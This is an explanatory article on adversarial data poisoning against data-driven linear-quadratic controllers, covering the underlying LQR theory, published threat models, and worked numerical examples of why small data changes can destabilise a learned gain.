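# Adversarial perturbations against data-driven linear-quadratic control

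## What is a linear-quadratic controller, and how is one learned from data?

A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a feedback controller that brings a system to rest while minimizing a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. Engineers usually compute it from a mathematical model of the system. In data-driven linear-quadratic control, they compute it from recorded measurements, with no model supplied in advance. An adversarial perturbation against such a design is a small, deliberate change to the measurements, or a disturbance of the system during recording, that leads the engineer to deploy a controller that performs badly or makes the system unstable.

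### The system, the gain and the cost

Time runs in discrete steps. At step t a vector x(t) of n numbers, the state, describes the system: the levels in a row of water tanks, say. A second vector u(t) of m numbers, the input, holds the control actions, such as the pump settings. The next state depends linearly on both:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves without input, and B describes how the inputs affect it. A state-feedback controller measures x and sets u = Kx, where the matrix K is the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t), which describes the closed loop, the system with its controller running. After t steps the state is (A + BK)ᵗx(0). The closed loop is stable, meaning the state decays to zero from any starting point, exactly when the spectral radius of A + BK (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below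 1.

For example, the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) has one state and one input. With no control, the state grows by a fifth at every step. With K = −0.5, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), and the state decays. A gain can fail by being too strong as well as too weak. With K = −2.3, the closed loop is x(t+1) = −1.1x(t), and the state alternates in sign while growing in magnitude.

Many gains stabilise a given system, and the quadratic cost picks one of them. The designer chooses two symmetric weight matrices, Q for the state and R for the input, and looks for the K that minimises the sum over all future steps of

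x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t)

Increasing Q relative to R makes the controller return the system to rest faster, but with larger control inputs. R must be positive definite (all its eigenvalues positive) so that every nonzero control input is penalized, while Q may have zero eigenvalues but no negative ones.

When A and B are known, the answer comes from the discrete-time algebraic Riccati equation, whose unknown is a symmetric matrix M:

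M = AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA + Q

K = −(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

The lowest cost that any controller can achieve from the starting state x(0) is x(0)ᵀMx(0). The equation sets this cost equal to the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost of everything after it. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact conditions under which the problem has a solution. Some gain must stabilise the system, and any mode of A that neither grows nor decays must contribute to the cost. The optimal gain is then unique and makes A + BK stable. In the one-state example with Q = R = 1, M is about 1.95 and K is about −0.79, so A + BK is about 0.41.

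### Learning the gain by way of a model

The usual reason for working from data is that accurate models become impractical to obtain as systems such as power grids grow in scale and complexity (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026, *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*). De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, write that identifying a model can also be difficult and slow when the measurements are noisy or the dynamics nonlinear.

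Suppose, then, that A and B are unknown. The engineer applies a sequence of inputs for T steps and records what happens. The recorded states go side by side into a matrix X, the inputs into U, and the states that followed one step later into Z. If the record is clean and free of noise, every column obeys the system equation, and therefore

Z = AX + BU

If Γ is the matrix that stacks U on top of X, the equation becomes Z = [B A]Γ, which is a set of linear equations for the unknown entries of B and A.

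The older method solves those equations by least squares. It chooses the estimates Â and B̂ that minimize the sum of the squared entries of Z − ÂX − B̂U, which gives [B̂ Â] = ZΓ†, where Γ† is the pseudoinverse of Γ. The designer then uses Â and B̂ in the Riccati equation as though they were exact, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. This is indirect design because the gain is computed from a model estimated from the data.

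In the one-state example, two recorded steps are enough to find A and B. If the state starts at x(0) = 1 and the inputs are u(0) = 0 and u(1) = −1, the state moves to 1.2 and then to 0.44, so X = (1, 1.2), U = (0, −1) and Z = (1.2, 0.44). The first column gives 1.2 = A and the second gives 0.44 = 1.2A − B, so A = 1.2 and B = 1.

### Learning the gain directly

De Persis and Tesi found a way to skip the estimates. Take any candidate gain K and look for a matrix G, with T rows and n columns, that satisfies

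ΓG = [K; I]

where the semicolon means that K sits on top of the identity matrix I. Row by row this is two demands, UG = K and XG = I. Each column of G is a recipe for mixing the recorded moments. It weights them so that the recorded states add up to a unit vector (one component equal to 1, the rest 0), and so that the recorded inputs add up to exactly the input that K would apply in that state. The system is linear, so mixing the recorded next states with the same weights must give the state that would have followed under K. In symbols,

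A + BK = [B A][K; I] = [B A]ΓG = ZG

The closed-loop matrix is now written in terms of the data and G, without A and B. In the small example, the gain of −0.79 gives G the entries 0.05 and 0.79, so ZG = 0.06 + 0.35 = 0.41, which matches the value from the Riccati equation. An engineer can therefore test a proposed gain without running it on the system, by solving for G and checking the eigenvalues of ZG.

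Turning the test into a design takes a little more algebra. Add up the LQR cost over the n starting states that are unit vectors. The total is

trace(QP) + trace(KᵀRKP)

where P, the controllability Gramian, is the solution of (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ − P + I = 0 and collects how far the closed loop carries those starting states over time. Replace A + BK by ZG and relax the equality to an inequality, which costs nothing because the minimum sits at the boundary anyway:

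ZGPGᵀZᵀ − P + I ⪯ 0

The sign ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns G and P still multiply each other, which would make the problem hard to solve. De Persis and Tesi remove the product by introducing L = GP. Since XG = I and UG = K, it follows that XL = P and UL = KP, and a standard manipulation (the Schur complement) repackages what is left into larger matrices in which every unknown enters linearly. The design problem becomes: minimise

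trace(QXL) + trace(S)

over L and an auxiliary symmetric matrix S that bounds the cost of the inputs, subject to

[XL − I, ZL; (ZL)ᵀ, XL] ⪰ 0

[S, R^½UL; (R^½UL)ᵀ, XL] ⪰ 0

and read off the gain as K = UL(XL)⁻¹. This is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective in which certain matrices, linear in the unknowns, must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and standard software handles them. Apart from the weights Q and R, which the designer chose, the only numbers that go in are Z, X and U.

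De Persis and Tesi tested the semidefinite program on a simulated chemical batch reactor with four states and two inputs, which is unstable without control. They applied random inputs for 15 steps from random initial conditions and recorded the response without noise. The program's gain differed by about 10⁻⁷, which is numerical rounding, from the gain that the Riccati equation gives for the true A and B.

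Indirect and direct design therefore give the same controller on clean data. With noisy data they differ, as Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021) explain in *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*. In indirect design, it is hard to carry the uncertainty in the data through the estimation step and into the choice of gain. Direct design is often more sensitive to inexact data, and making it robust, for instance by adding a penalty term to the objective, reduces performance somewhat.

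### What the recording must contain

Both routes need Γ to have full row rank, which means that none of its n + m rows is a linear combination of the others. In direct design, this guarantees that every gain K has a matrix G satisfying ΓG = [K; I], so the program can search over all gains. Without full row rank, some gains have no such G, and the optimal gain may be among them. In least squares, the best-fitting pair A, B is unique if Γ has full row rank; otherwise, infinitely many pairs fit the data equally well.

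The condition is easy to violate by accident. Suppose the engineer had recorded the one-state system while a controller u = −0.5x was already running. Every recorded input would then be −0.5 times the recorded state, so the two rows of Γ would be proportional, and one could learn only that each state is 0.7 times the one before. The true pair A = 1.2, B = 1 fits this record, but so do A = 2.2, B = 3 and A = 0.7, B = 0, and in the last of these the input has no effect on the system.

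The remedy is an input that varies enough, a requirement that persistent excitation makes precise. An input is persistently exciting of order k if the rows of its Hankel matrix are linearly independent. The first column of this matrix stacks the inputs u(0) to u(k−1), the second stacks u(1) to u(k), and so on to the end of the record. A result of Willems and coauthors, known as the fundamental lemma, shows that Γ has full row rank if the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1 and the system is controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other. For a controllable system, the engineer can therefore ensure this condition on states and inputs by choosing the inputs alone, before taking any measurements. The lemma gets its name from a broader result, that every trajectory of a given length the system could produce is a linear combination of segments from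 one sufficiently excited recording.

*Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) gives an elementary proof that the rows of Γ are independent. Suppose they were dependent, so that some fixed row vectors ξ and η, not both zero, satisfied ξx(t) + ηu(t) = 0 at every recorded step. The relation also holds one step later, and substituting the system equation gives a relation between x(t), u(t) and u(t+1). Repeating this n times gives n + 1 relations between the state and n + 1 successive inputs. But if the input is persistently exciting of order n + 1, at most n such relations can be independent. The n + 1 relations are therefore dependent, which is possible only if η is zero. Controllability then implies that ξ is also zero, so the rows of Γ must be independent.

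The excitation condition also requires the recording length T to be at least (m+1)n + m. For the batch reactor this minimum is 14 steps, and the simulation used 15. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for Γ to have full rank. The recording of the one-state system above has two steps, one fewer than the condition requires, yet its Γ has full rank, which anyone with the data can check.

Direct design skips the step of computing A and B, but for LQR it generally needs data that would determine them anyway. *Data informativity*, by van Waarde and colleagues, proves that data which determine the optimal gain also determine A and B, except in a degenerate case where the system is already stable and the optimal controller applies no input. Stabilisation alone can be done with less informative data. The paper gives an example of an unstable two-state system with a record of only two steps.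 Infinitely many pairs A, B fit that record, but the single gain K = [−1, −0.5] stabilises all of them.

The state of an unstable system may grow very large during the experiment. The engineer can at least use the minimum length to work out beforehand how long the system must run uncontrolled. Van Waarde and colleagues extend the lemma to several short experiments that are exciting when taken together, even if none is exciting alone. If a stabilising gain is already available, even a mediocre one, De Persis and Tesi suggest leaving it on and adding an exciting signal to the control input.

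### Designing once, then running

In the design phase, the engineer runs the experiment, stores the data, and computes K from them. In the operating phase, the controller multiplies each measured state by that fixed K and no longer uses the data. Sasahara (2025), in *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, compares the two phases to training and testing in machine learning. Between the experiment and the computation, the data may travel over a network and sit in storage for some time. An error that enters the data during this time carries over into K and remains there for as long as the controller runs.

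Other methods keep learning during operation. *Stability-Certified On-Policy Data-Driven LQR via Recursive Learning and Policy Gradient* (2024) distinguishes off-policy design, which uses a recorded batch of data and either of the routes above, from on-policy design, which evaluates the current gain on data collected while using it. The semidefinite program is poorly suited to continual updating because its unknown L has T rows, so the problem grows with every new measurement.

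Data-enabled policy optimisation, or DeePO, avoids this. It summarises the record in sample covariances, whose size does not depend on T, and adjusts the gain in small steps that lower the cost. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) credits it with making online, direct LQR design possible from a single closed-loop trajectory, whereas earlier gradient methods needed many separate runs of the system. *Linear Convergence of Data-Enabled Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Tracking* (2024) extends the approach to controllers that follow a reference signal and proves that it converges to the optimum at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. When used online, DeePO keeps updating the gain with measurements from a system that the controller is already driving.

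## What is the attacker assumed to want, know and be able to change?

Data poisoning means changing the data from which a controller is learned. How dangerous it is depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, were to their knowledge the first to analyse such attacks on data-driven control, and later authors have changed nearly all of their assumptions. Comparing the results therefore requires separating the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and need for stealth.

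### Goal

Write D for the clean data, Δ for the attacker's changes, and K(D + Δ) for the gain that the designer computes from the altered data. Most authors study an attacker who wants to destabilise the true system, which means

ρ(A + BK(D + Δ)) ≥ 1

where ρ is the spectral radius. Other attackers want the gain to have a high LQR cost on the true system, whether or not the loop stays stable. An attacker may also pick a gain K̄ in advance and steer the designer towards it, by making ‖K(D + Δ) − K̄‖ as small as possible. Russo and Proutiere show how far steering can go in Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, a method that fits a controller so that the closed loop resembles a model of the behaviour the designer wants. If the data are varied enough and the attacker may change the recorded inputs by a large enough amount, those changes alone can lead the designer to any controller parameters whatever.

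An attacker can try to raise the true cost or the apparent cost, which is the cost of controlling the system that the altered data describe. In *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, Anand (2025) has the attacker maximise the apparent cost, which the designer's own program returns. The true cost need not rise with it. The one-state system from before, A = 1.2, B = 1, shows this. Its optimal gain is −0.79, and its lowest cost from x(0) = 1 is 1.95. If the altered data describe the system A = 0.9837, B = 0.0867, the designer computes a cost of about 10 but arrives at the same gain, so the attack does no harm. The example is also an exception to Anand's theorem that every nonzero attack raises the true cost. Russo and Proutiere avoid relying on the apparent cost by scoring the designer's controller on the clean data.

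In LQR design the optimal gain is unique, so an attacker who knows the weights Q and R can predict it. A designer who only wants stability is harder to predict, since many gains stabilise the same system. Digge and colleagues therefore call an attack effective only if every gain that stabilises the apparent system fails to stabilise the true one. Anand sets a much weaker condition, that the gains the designer might compute include one destabilising gain chosen by the attacker.

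### Knowledge

A white-box attacker knows the system matrices A and B, the design method and the clean data. Sasahara mostly assumes this attacker in order to find the worst that could happen, but concedes that it may be unrealistic. Sasahara's grey-box attacker knows the system and the method but not the exact data. This attacker simulates their own data, computes a perturbation for it, and adds that perturbation to the real data. A data-only attacker has recorded data but no model of the system.

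The labels do not quite rank attackers from strong to weak, because clean and sufficiently varied data determine A and B. An attacker who has only such data therefore knows the system and lacks at most the design method. Noisy data give only an estimate of A and B. The missing design method is therefore more novel than the missing system model in the threat model of Digge and colleagues, whose attacker needs to know only that the designer's gain will stabilise the apparent system.

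Digge and colleagues cite Russo and Proutiere as an example of work assuming explicit knowledge of the system model. But Russo and Proutiere write that their attacker does not know the plant, only the data and which optimisation problem the designer solves.

### Access

Sasahara allows an attacker who reaches the stored records to change each matrix separately, so the designer works from Z + Δ_Z, X + Δ_X and U + Δ_U. This assumption is generous to the attacker. When the data come from a single experiment, most states appear twice, in Z as the outcome of one step and in X as the start of the next, so separate changes can leave two different values for the same state.

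On the sensor channel, between the system and the recorder, the attacker replaces each reading by

x̃(t) = x(t) + a(t)

and the same false value enters both matrices. Anand places the attacker here, able to listen to inputs and sensors but to write only to the sensors. One of Anand's two attacks needs the complete clean record before the attacker can compute even the first a(t). It would suit a network that carries the data in one batch after the experiment, and not one that carries each reading live.

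Russo and Proutiere let the attacker change the recorded inputs as well as the measurements. Digge and colleagues assume the attacker does not change the inputs, because the designer chose them and could more easily notice a change.

The attacker can also leave every record untouched and disturb the system itself while the designer gathers data. The state then obeys

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + B_a a(t)

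where the matrix B_a describes how the attacker's input a(t) acts on the state. A change to a stored number stays where it is, but a disturbance carries over into the states that follow. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, study this kind of access in continuous time. In their main case the roles are reversed. An adversary is learning from data how best to disturb a system, and a defender who knows the system adds feedback to mislead them. The paper also treats the opposite case, in which an attacker adds a = Fx, with a gain F of their choosing, while a designer is learning an LQR gain. Every measurement is then accurate. The data faithfully describe a system with A + B_a F in place of A, and the designer's mistake is to suppose that this system will still be there when the attacker stops.

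### Budget and stealth

An entrywise limit, ‖Δ‖max ≤ ε, caps the change in each entry at ε. A relative limit scales the cap to the largest entry in each data matrix, so ‖Δ_X‖max ≤ ε‖X‖max, and likewise for Z and U. If the one-state system runs almost freely and grows from 1 to about 12.8 over 14 steps, a relative limit of 0.5% allows any reading to change by up to 0.064, which is more than 6% of the first reading.

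A limit on total energy caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The batch reactor record of De Persis and Tesi has 150 entries across Z, X and U. If each entry can change by at most ε, this total can reach about 12ε, but only when the changes are spread evenly. An attacker limited only by a total of 12ε could change a single reading by that amount. Russo and Proutiere allow any convex norm as the measure of size, and also limit the share of samples the attacker may change.

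Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, instead assume that the attacker can change the stored outputs of unprotected sensors arbitrarily but cannot change those of protected sensors. Their controller is predictive and uses the stored record to replan its inputs as the system runs. Fotiadis and colleagues set no limit but add a penalty to the attacker's objective. In their second case, the attacker minimises ‖K(F) − K̄‖² + trace(FᵀHF), where K(F) is the gain that the designer learns under the disturbance and H is a positive definite matrix that penalises strong feedback.

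Many authors let a small budget stand in for stealth. The designer, however, never sees Δ, only D + Δ, and cannot tell that a reading is off by half a percent without a second copy of it or a fairly exact idea of what it should have been. Smallness protects the attacker against a designer who has one or the other. Anand asks instead that the attack pass a particular test. The designer raises an alarm if

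‖Wx̃‖ / ‖u‖ > γ

where the norms run over the whole experiment, W weights the sensors and γ is a threshold. The test limits how strongly the recorded state may respond to the input. It does not limit the distance between x̃ and x, so an attacker can replace the entire record and still pass. Digge and colleagues set neither a budget nor a detector. They do require the altered data to fit some controllable linear system, and one version of their attack also keeps the two copies of each state in agreement.

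### The attack as a two-level problem

For a white-box attacker with an entrywise budget who wants to destabilise the system, the assumptions combine into one problem:

maximise ρ(A + BK̂) over all Δ with ‖Δ‖max ≤ ε,

where K̂ is the gain that minimises the LQR cost computed from D + Δ.

The second line is the designer's problem, which is nested inside the attacker's. This is Sasahara's formulation. Russo and Proutiere's more general version allows any objective for the attacker and any loss for the designer, so replacing ρ with the true cost, or with the negative of the distance to a chosen gain, covers the other goals.

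The attacker moves first, altering the data before the designer solves the inner problem. A designer who believes the data are genuine then computes the gain in the usual way. Digge and colleagues point out that this is a Stackelberg game, with the attacker as leader and the designer as follower. Moving first helps a white-box attacker, who can predict the designer's response by computing K(D + Δ) for any candidate Δ before choosing one. However, the attacker cannot revise Δ once the designer has computed the gain. A designer who suspected tampering would solve a different inner problem, and the attacker's calculation would no longer hold.

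The designer's inner problem is convex, but the attacker's outer problem is not. If it were, the halfway point between two destabilising perturbations would also destabilise the system. The two-step record X = (1, 1.2), U = (0, −1), Z = (1.2, 0.44) is enough to show that this can fail. Let the attacker change only the last reading, 0.44, and let Q = R = 1:

| Last reading | Apparent B | Designer's gain | True closed loop |
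|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (clean) | 1 | −0.79 | 0.41, stable |
| 1.34 | 0.1 | −3.84 | −2.64, unstable |
| −6.56 | 8 | −0.15 | 1.05, unstable |
| −2.61 (halfway between the two attacks) | 4.05 | −0.28 | 0.92, stable |

A reading of 1.34 makes the input look ten times weaker than it is, so the designer's controller applies far too much of it. A reading of −6.56 makes the input look eight times stronger, so the controller applies almost none. A range of perturbations between these two does not destabilise the system. These changes are enormous and only illustrate how the problem is structured.

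Because of this shape, a search that starts from the clean data can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Sasahara and the team of Russo and Proutiere both say that their algorithms find only local optima. Sasahara describes the white-box attacker as setting an upper bound on the impact of an attack, which is true of the best attack such an attacker could make. A local search may find a weaker attack, so a controller that survives it may still fail against a stronger one.

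### The published threat models

The next table places the main papers on the five axes. It includes Sasahara's 2023 conference paper, *Adversarial Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control for Destabilization*, which introduced the gradient method that the 2025 paper extends.

| Paper | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere, 2021 | Raise the designer's loss, destabilise, or steer | Data and design method, no model | Recorded inputs and outputs | Size of the change and share of samples | Small norm |
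| Sasahara, 2023 | Destabilise | System and design method | Recorded states and inputs | Bounded size | Small norm |
| Sasahara, 2025 | Destabilise | White-box, with a grey-box variant | Recorded states and inputs | Largest entry, absolute or relative | Small norm |
| Fotiadis and colleagues, 2025 | Steer to a chosen gain | System and the learner's objective, not the learning algorithm | Physical input during data collection | Penalty on the feedback gain | No test to pass |
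| Anand, 2025, revised 2026 | Destabilise, or raise the cost | Data and design method, no model | Sensor channel | Only what the detector allows | Pass a detector on the ratio of state to input |
| Digge and colleagues, 2026 | Destabilise under every gain the designer might choose | Data only | Recorded states | None | Data must fit a controllable linear system |
| Shinohara and colleagues, 2026 | Unspecified (worst case) | Everything | Stored outputs | Unprotected sensors only, any size | None |

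No two rows share all the same assumptions, except perhaps Sasahara's, so perturbation sizes from different papers are rarely comparable.

### Would anyone attack this way?

Sasahara describes two ways an attacker could alter the data: tampering with it in transit over a network, and infecting a data logger or similar device with malware. Digge and colleagues add tampering with stored data. Shinohara and colleagues assume that some records are protected but others remain vulnerable, because protecting every sensor, link and data store is often too expensive. These attacks are plausible, especially when a company installs new controllers based on recorded data without checking the controllers against a physical model, which is the setting that worries Sasahara most.

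The assumption about what the attacker knows is less plausible. An outsider who has A, B, Q, R and the exact record would already have deep access to the organisation. Shinohara and colleagues call their all-knowing attacker unrealistic but keep the assumption for worst-case analysis. That use is appropriate because a defence that works against such an attacker also works against weaker ones.

Somebody with that much access might well prefer a cruder attack, such as wiping the record or falsifying measurements while the system is running. Earlier research on false data injection mostly considered the second kind. Wiping the record forces the designer to repeat the experiment but perhaps does little other harm. Falsifying live measurements can do damage at once, but the attacker has to keep their access while they do it. The best argument for poisoning is that the damage comes through the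 gain, which stays in use after the intruder has left. The attacker in the model of Digge and colleagues never touches the sensors or actuators of the running system.

A destabilising gain may not stay in service for long, because an unstable loop is easy to notice. In one of Sasahara's simulations, of three connected water tanks, the attack moves the largest eigenvalue of the closed loop to 1.0016. With a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, the unstable part of the state doubles about every 43 seconds and grows a thousandfold in a little over seven minutes. An engineer watching a trial run would probably see this and go back to the old controller. Anand suggests that the attacker could keep falsifying measurements after deployment, which would hide the instability but require continued access to the system. A gain that only raises the quadratic cost might stay in service for much longer. Attacks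 that raise the cost therefore seem the more believable threat, although destabilisation gets most of the attention.

The evidence that these attacks work comes from simulation. Sasahara used six benchmark models, Digge and colleagues used a batch reactor, and Fotiadis and colleagues used an aircraft model. Neither they nor Anand describe anyone altering a real controller's design data. Anand does list a 2021 case study by Russo, Molinari and Proutiere on data poisoning in buildings, which uses the Live-In Lab at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, as its example. For the two access routes, Sasahara cites work on tampering with encrypted control systems and on malware on industrial controllers. This work makes it believable that an attacker could gain access, but not yet that an attacker would use that access to poison a controller's design.

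## Why can a small change in the data produce an unstable controller?

A designer who has only data can check stability only against those data. The semidefinite program for direct design returns a gain and a certificate, a matrix that proves the gain stabilises the system the data describe. If someone has altered the data, the proof is still correct, but it applies to the system the altered data describe. Whether the gain also stabilises the true system depends on how far apart the two systems are and how much error the gain tolerates.

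### What the certificate proves

Suppose the designer receives Z̃ = Z + Δ_Z in place of Z, and Γ̃ = Γ + Δ_Γ in place of Γ, where Δ_Γ stacks the input changes Δ_U on the state changes Δ_X. The program finds a G with Γ̃G = [K; I] and a positive definite P with

Z̃GPGᵀZ̃ᵀ − P + I ⪯ 0

An inequality of this kind, called a Lyapunov inequality, proves that the matrix Z̃G is stable. With clean data Z̃G would equal A + BK. With altered data, multiplying Γ̃G = [K; I] by the true [B A] gives

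A + BK = Z̃G + (AΔ_X + BΔ_U − Δ_Z)G

The first term on the right is the apparent closed loop, which the designer has made stable. The second term is the error, which the designer cannot compute without knowing the changes and the true A and B. Tiny changes can make this error large because G multiplies them.

The bracket is zero when the changes themselves obey the system equation, Δ_Z = AΔ_X + BΔ_U, so only changes that violate this equation can do harm. If an attacker replaced the whole record with another genuine record of the same system, the designer would arrive at the same gain, even if the two records were very different.

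The program can also fail to find any gain, in which case the designer would see that something is wrong. For the attacks that degrade performance, Anand rules out this failure by requiring that the operator can always compute a controller from the altered data.

### A one-state example

For example, a designer might use two one-step experiments to estimate a and b in the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), where the true values are a = 1.1 and b = 0.1. The first experiment starts from x = 1 with no input and reaches x = 1.1, which gives the estimate of a. The second starts from x = 0 with u = 1 and reaches x = 0.1, which gives the estimate of b.

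If the input weight R is negligible, the best gain brings the state to zero in one step, so K = −a/b = −11 and the closed loop is 0. If an attacker changes the 0.1 reading to 0.05, the input appears half as strong as it is, so the designer doubles the gain to −22. The designer calculates a closed loop of 1.1 − 0.05 × 22 = 0, but the true closed loop is 1.1 − 0.1 × 22 = −1.1, which is unstable. In the notation above, G = (1, −22), so a change of 0.05 in the data becomes a change of 1.1 in the loop.

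With Q = 1 and R = 0.01, the same change does much less:

| Input weight | Reading | Gain | Apparent loop | True loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.1 | −11 | 0 | 0 |
| Negligible | 0.05 | −22 | 0 | −1.1 |
| R = 0.01 | 0.1 | −7.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| R = 0.01 | 0.05 | −9.64 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Every gain between −21 and −1 stabilises this system, so the attacker has to push the designed gain below −21. With negligible input weight, that happens once the reading falls below 0.0524, an error of about 0.048. With R = 0.01, the reading has to fall to about 0.011, an error of about 0.089. The second error is larger because the input penalty keeps the gain's magnitude from growing in proportion as the input appears weaker.

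With negligible input weight, an attacker who raises the reading has to take it from 0.1 to 1.1 before the gain becomes too weak to stabilise the system. This change is 21 times as large as the one needed when lowering the reading.

The controller with its closed-loop eigenvalue at 0 tolerates about half as much data error as the one at 0.40, even though its eigenvalue is as far from the unit circle as possible. In Sasahara's simulation of three water tanks, the clean data give a controller whose largest closed-loop eigenvalue is 0.0012, which makes the attack look more striking. But eigenvalues that close to zero suggest that the input weight hardly restrains the gain, and in the one-state example this is the fragile case.

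### Why the classical margins of LQR do not help

This fragility may be surprising because control engineers know LQR as a robust design. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) restates the classical continuous-time result that the loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any number above one half, or if the phase at the input shifts by up to 60 degrees either way.

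The gain part is easy to prove for one state. For ẋ = ax + bu, the Riccati equation is 2aM − b²M²/R + Q = 0, and the optimal gain is −bM/R. Multiply that gain by k, and the closed loop becomes ẋ = (a − kb²M/R)x. Using the Riccati equation to replace a gives

M(a − kb²M/R) = −Q/2 − (k − ½)b²M²/R

which is negative for every k from one half upwards. Since M is positive, the state decays. *gain margins lqr* (2017) proves the same for several inputs by means of a Lyapunov function, on the assumption that R is diagonal and that each input has its own multiplier.

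If the true b is k times the designer's estimate, the true loop behaves as the apparent system would with its gain multiplied by k. The attack in the example makes k = 2, which would not destabilize a continuous-time LQR loop. The discrete-time loop has only a finite margin, because a + kbK falls below −1 once k is large enough. The controller holds each input for a whole sampling period, so too strong an input carries the state past zero to a point farther away than where it started. The loop stays stable when the gain of −11 is multiplied by up to 1.91, or the gain of −7.03 by up to 2.99.

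Discrete-time LQR has no fixed guaranteed margins like the continuous-time gain margin of one half and phase margin of 60 degrees. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derives margins that depend on the singular values of the matrices describing the regulator. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* calls the discrete-time guarantees generally weaker. Postlethwaite (2000), answering an emailed question about the robustness of LQR, notes that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases. These guarantees do not extend to controllers that must estimate the state from noisy outputs, which have no guaranteed margins even in continuous time.

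The margins also cover only certain kinds of error. Chen (2014), in *On the Robustness of the Linear Quadratic Regulator via Perturbation Analysis*, recounts a dispute that began in 1984, when Soroka and Shaked argued that small changes in the input matrix can destabilise an LQR loop. Their continuous-time example had an input weight close to zero and therefore very high gains. In 1996 Zhang and coauthors raised a similar doubt about regulators with a very high state weight, when the system and input matrices change together. Chen answers that the classical margins still hold in a general sense, but that the solution of the Riccati equation becomes far more sensitive to errors in its coefficients as the weights approach zero or infinity.

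Even a large stability margin covers only systems close to the model used to design the controller. When someone has poisoned the data, that model is the apparent system, and the attacker succeeds by moving it until the true system falls outside the margin.

### Why an attacker does more harm than noise of the same size

Repeating the experiment removes much of the harm that noise does. Suppose that a sensor adds +0.05 or −0.05 to the 0.1 reading, with equal probability. With negligible input weight, a single experiment then gives an unstable controller half the time. If the designer repeats the experiment 100 times and fits b by least squares, the estimate is the average reading, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.005. The controller becomes unstable only if the error reaches −0.048, which is more than nine standard deviations from zero. But if an attacker subtracts 0.05 from every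 reading, or a badly calibrated sensor reads 0.05 too low, the average stays at 0.05 however often the designer repeats the experiment.

An attacker can also combine changes to different entries. For small changes Δ_i to the N entries of the record, the change in the spectral radius is approximately

s₁Δ₁ + s₂Δ₂ + … + s_NΔ_N

where the sensitivity s_i is the derivative with respect to entry i. If each entry may move by at most ε, the attacker gives every change the sign of its sensitivity and gains ε(|s₁| + … + |s_N|). With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only ε√(s₁² + … + s_N²). The ratio of the two is at most √N, which it reaches when all the sensitivities have the same magnitude.

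The one-state record has six entries, including the two starting states and the two inputs. With negligible input weight, the loop changes by 11 times any change in the 0.1 reading and by 12.1 times any change in that experiment's starting state. The other four factors lie between 0.1 and 1.1. These factors are derivatives of the loop itself because the clean loop is exactly 0, and it can leave the stable range on either side. The six factors add up to 26.4 and their root-sum-square is 16.5, so the attacker's advantage is 26.4/16.5 = 1.6. The maximum for six entries is √6 ≈ 2.4.

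Solving the example exactly shows that changing every entry by 0.021 is enough to bring the loop to −1, whereas the rough calculation above predicts 1/26.4 ≈ 0.038. The prediction is too high because the gain −a/b grows faster and faster as the estimate of b approaches zero. Perturbations with random signs are less effective than the formula suggests. At a size of 0.026, they destabilise the loop only when the 0.1 reading decreases and the starting state of the same experiment increases, which happens in one case in four.

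Sasahara's 2023 paper simulates a random attack that also moves every entry by +ε or −ε, so its results can be compared with the first-order estimate. The inverted pendulum data contain 33 state readings and 10 inputs, so to first order the adversarial attack's advantage over the random one is at most √43 ≈ 6.6. In the simulations, the random attack needed perturbations about ten times as large. The paper counts a perturbation size as sufficient when at least 80% of trials end in instability. To first order, random signs raise the spectral radius in only half of the trials, so random perturbations that reach 80% must be large enough for the first-order approximation to fail.

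The 2025 simulations show the same effect more strongly. Sasahara compares an iterative attack with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, whose typical size is ε/√3. For a system with four states and one input, the record would have 90 entries, so by the formula the attack's advantage could be at most √3 × √90 ≈ 16. The gap was about tenfold in four of the six benchmark systems, which is within that limit, but about a hundredfold in the other two. Choosing the signs well therefore explains a good part of the attacker's advantage, and the curvature of the map from data to gain presumably explains much of the rest.

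### When only part of the record is corrupted

A longer record reduces the effect of noise, but not the effect of an attacker who controls every entry. Suppose the gain depends about equally on all N entries, so that each sensitivity is about c/N for some constant c. Noise of size ε in every entry then changes the spectral radius by about εc/√N, which shrinks as the record grows. An attacker who can change every entry by up to ε can change the spectral radius by εc, however long the record is. If the attacker can change only k entries, each by up to ε, the effect is at most εck/N, so a long enough record makes this attack harmless too.

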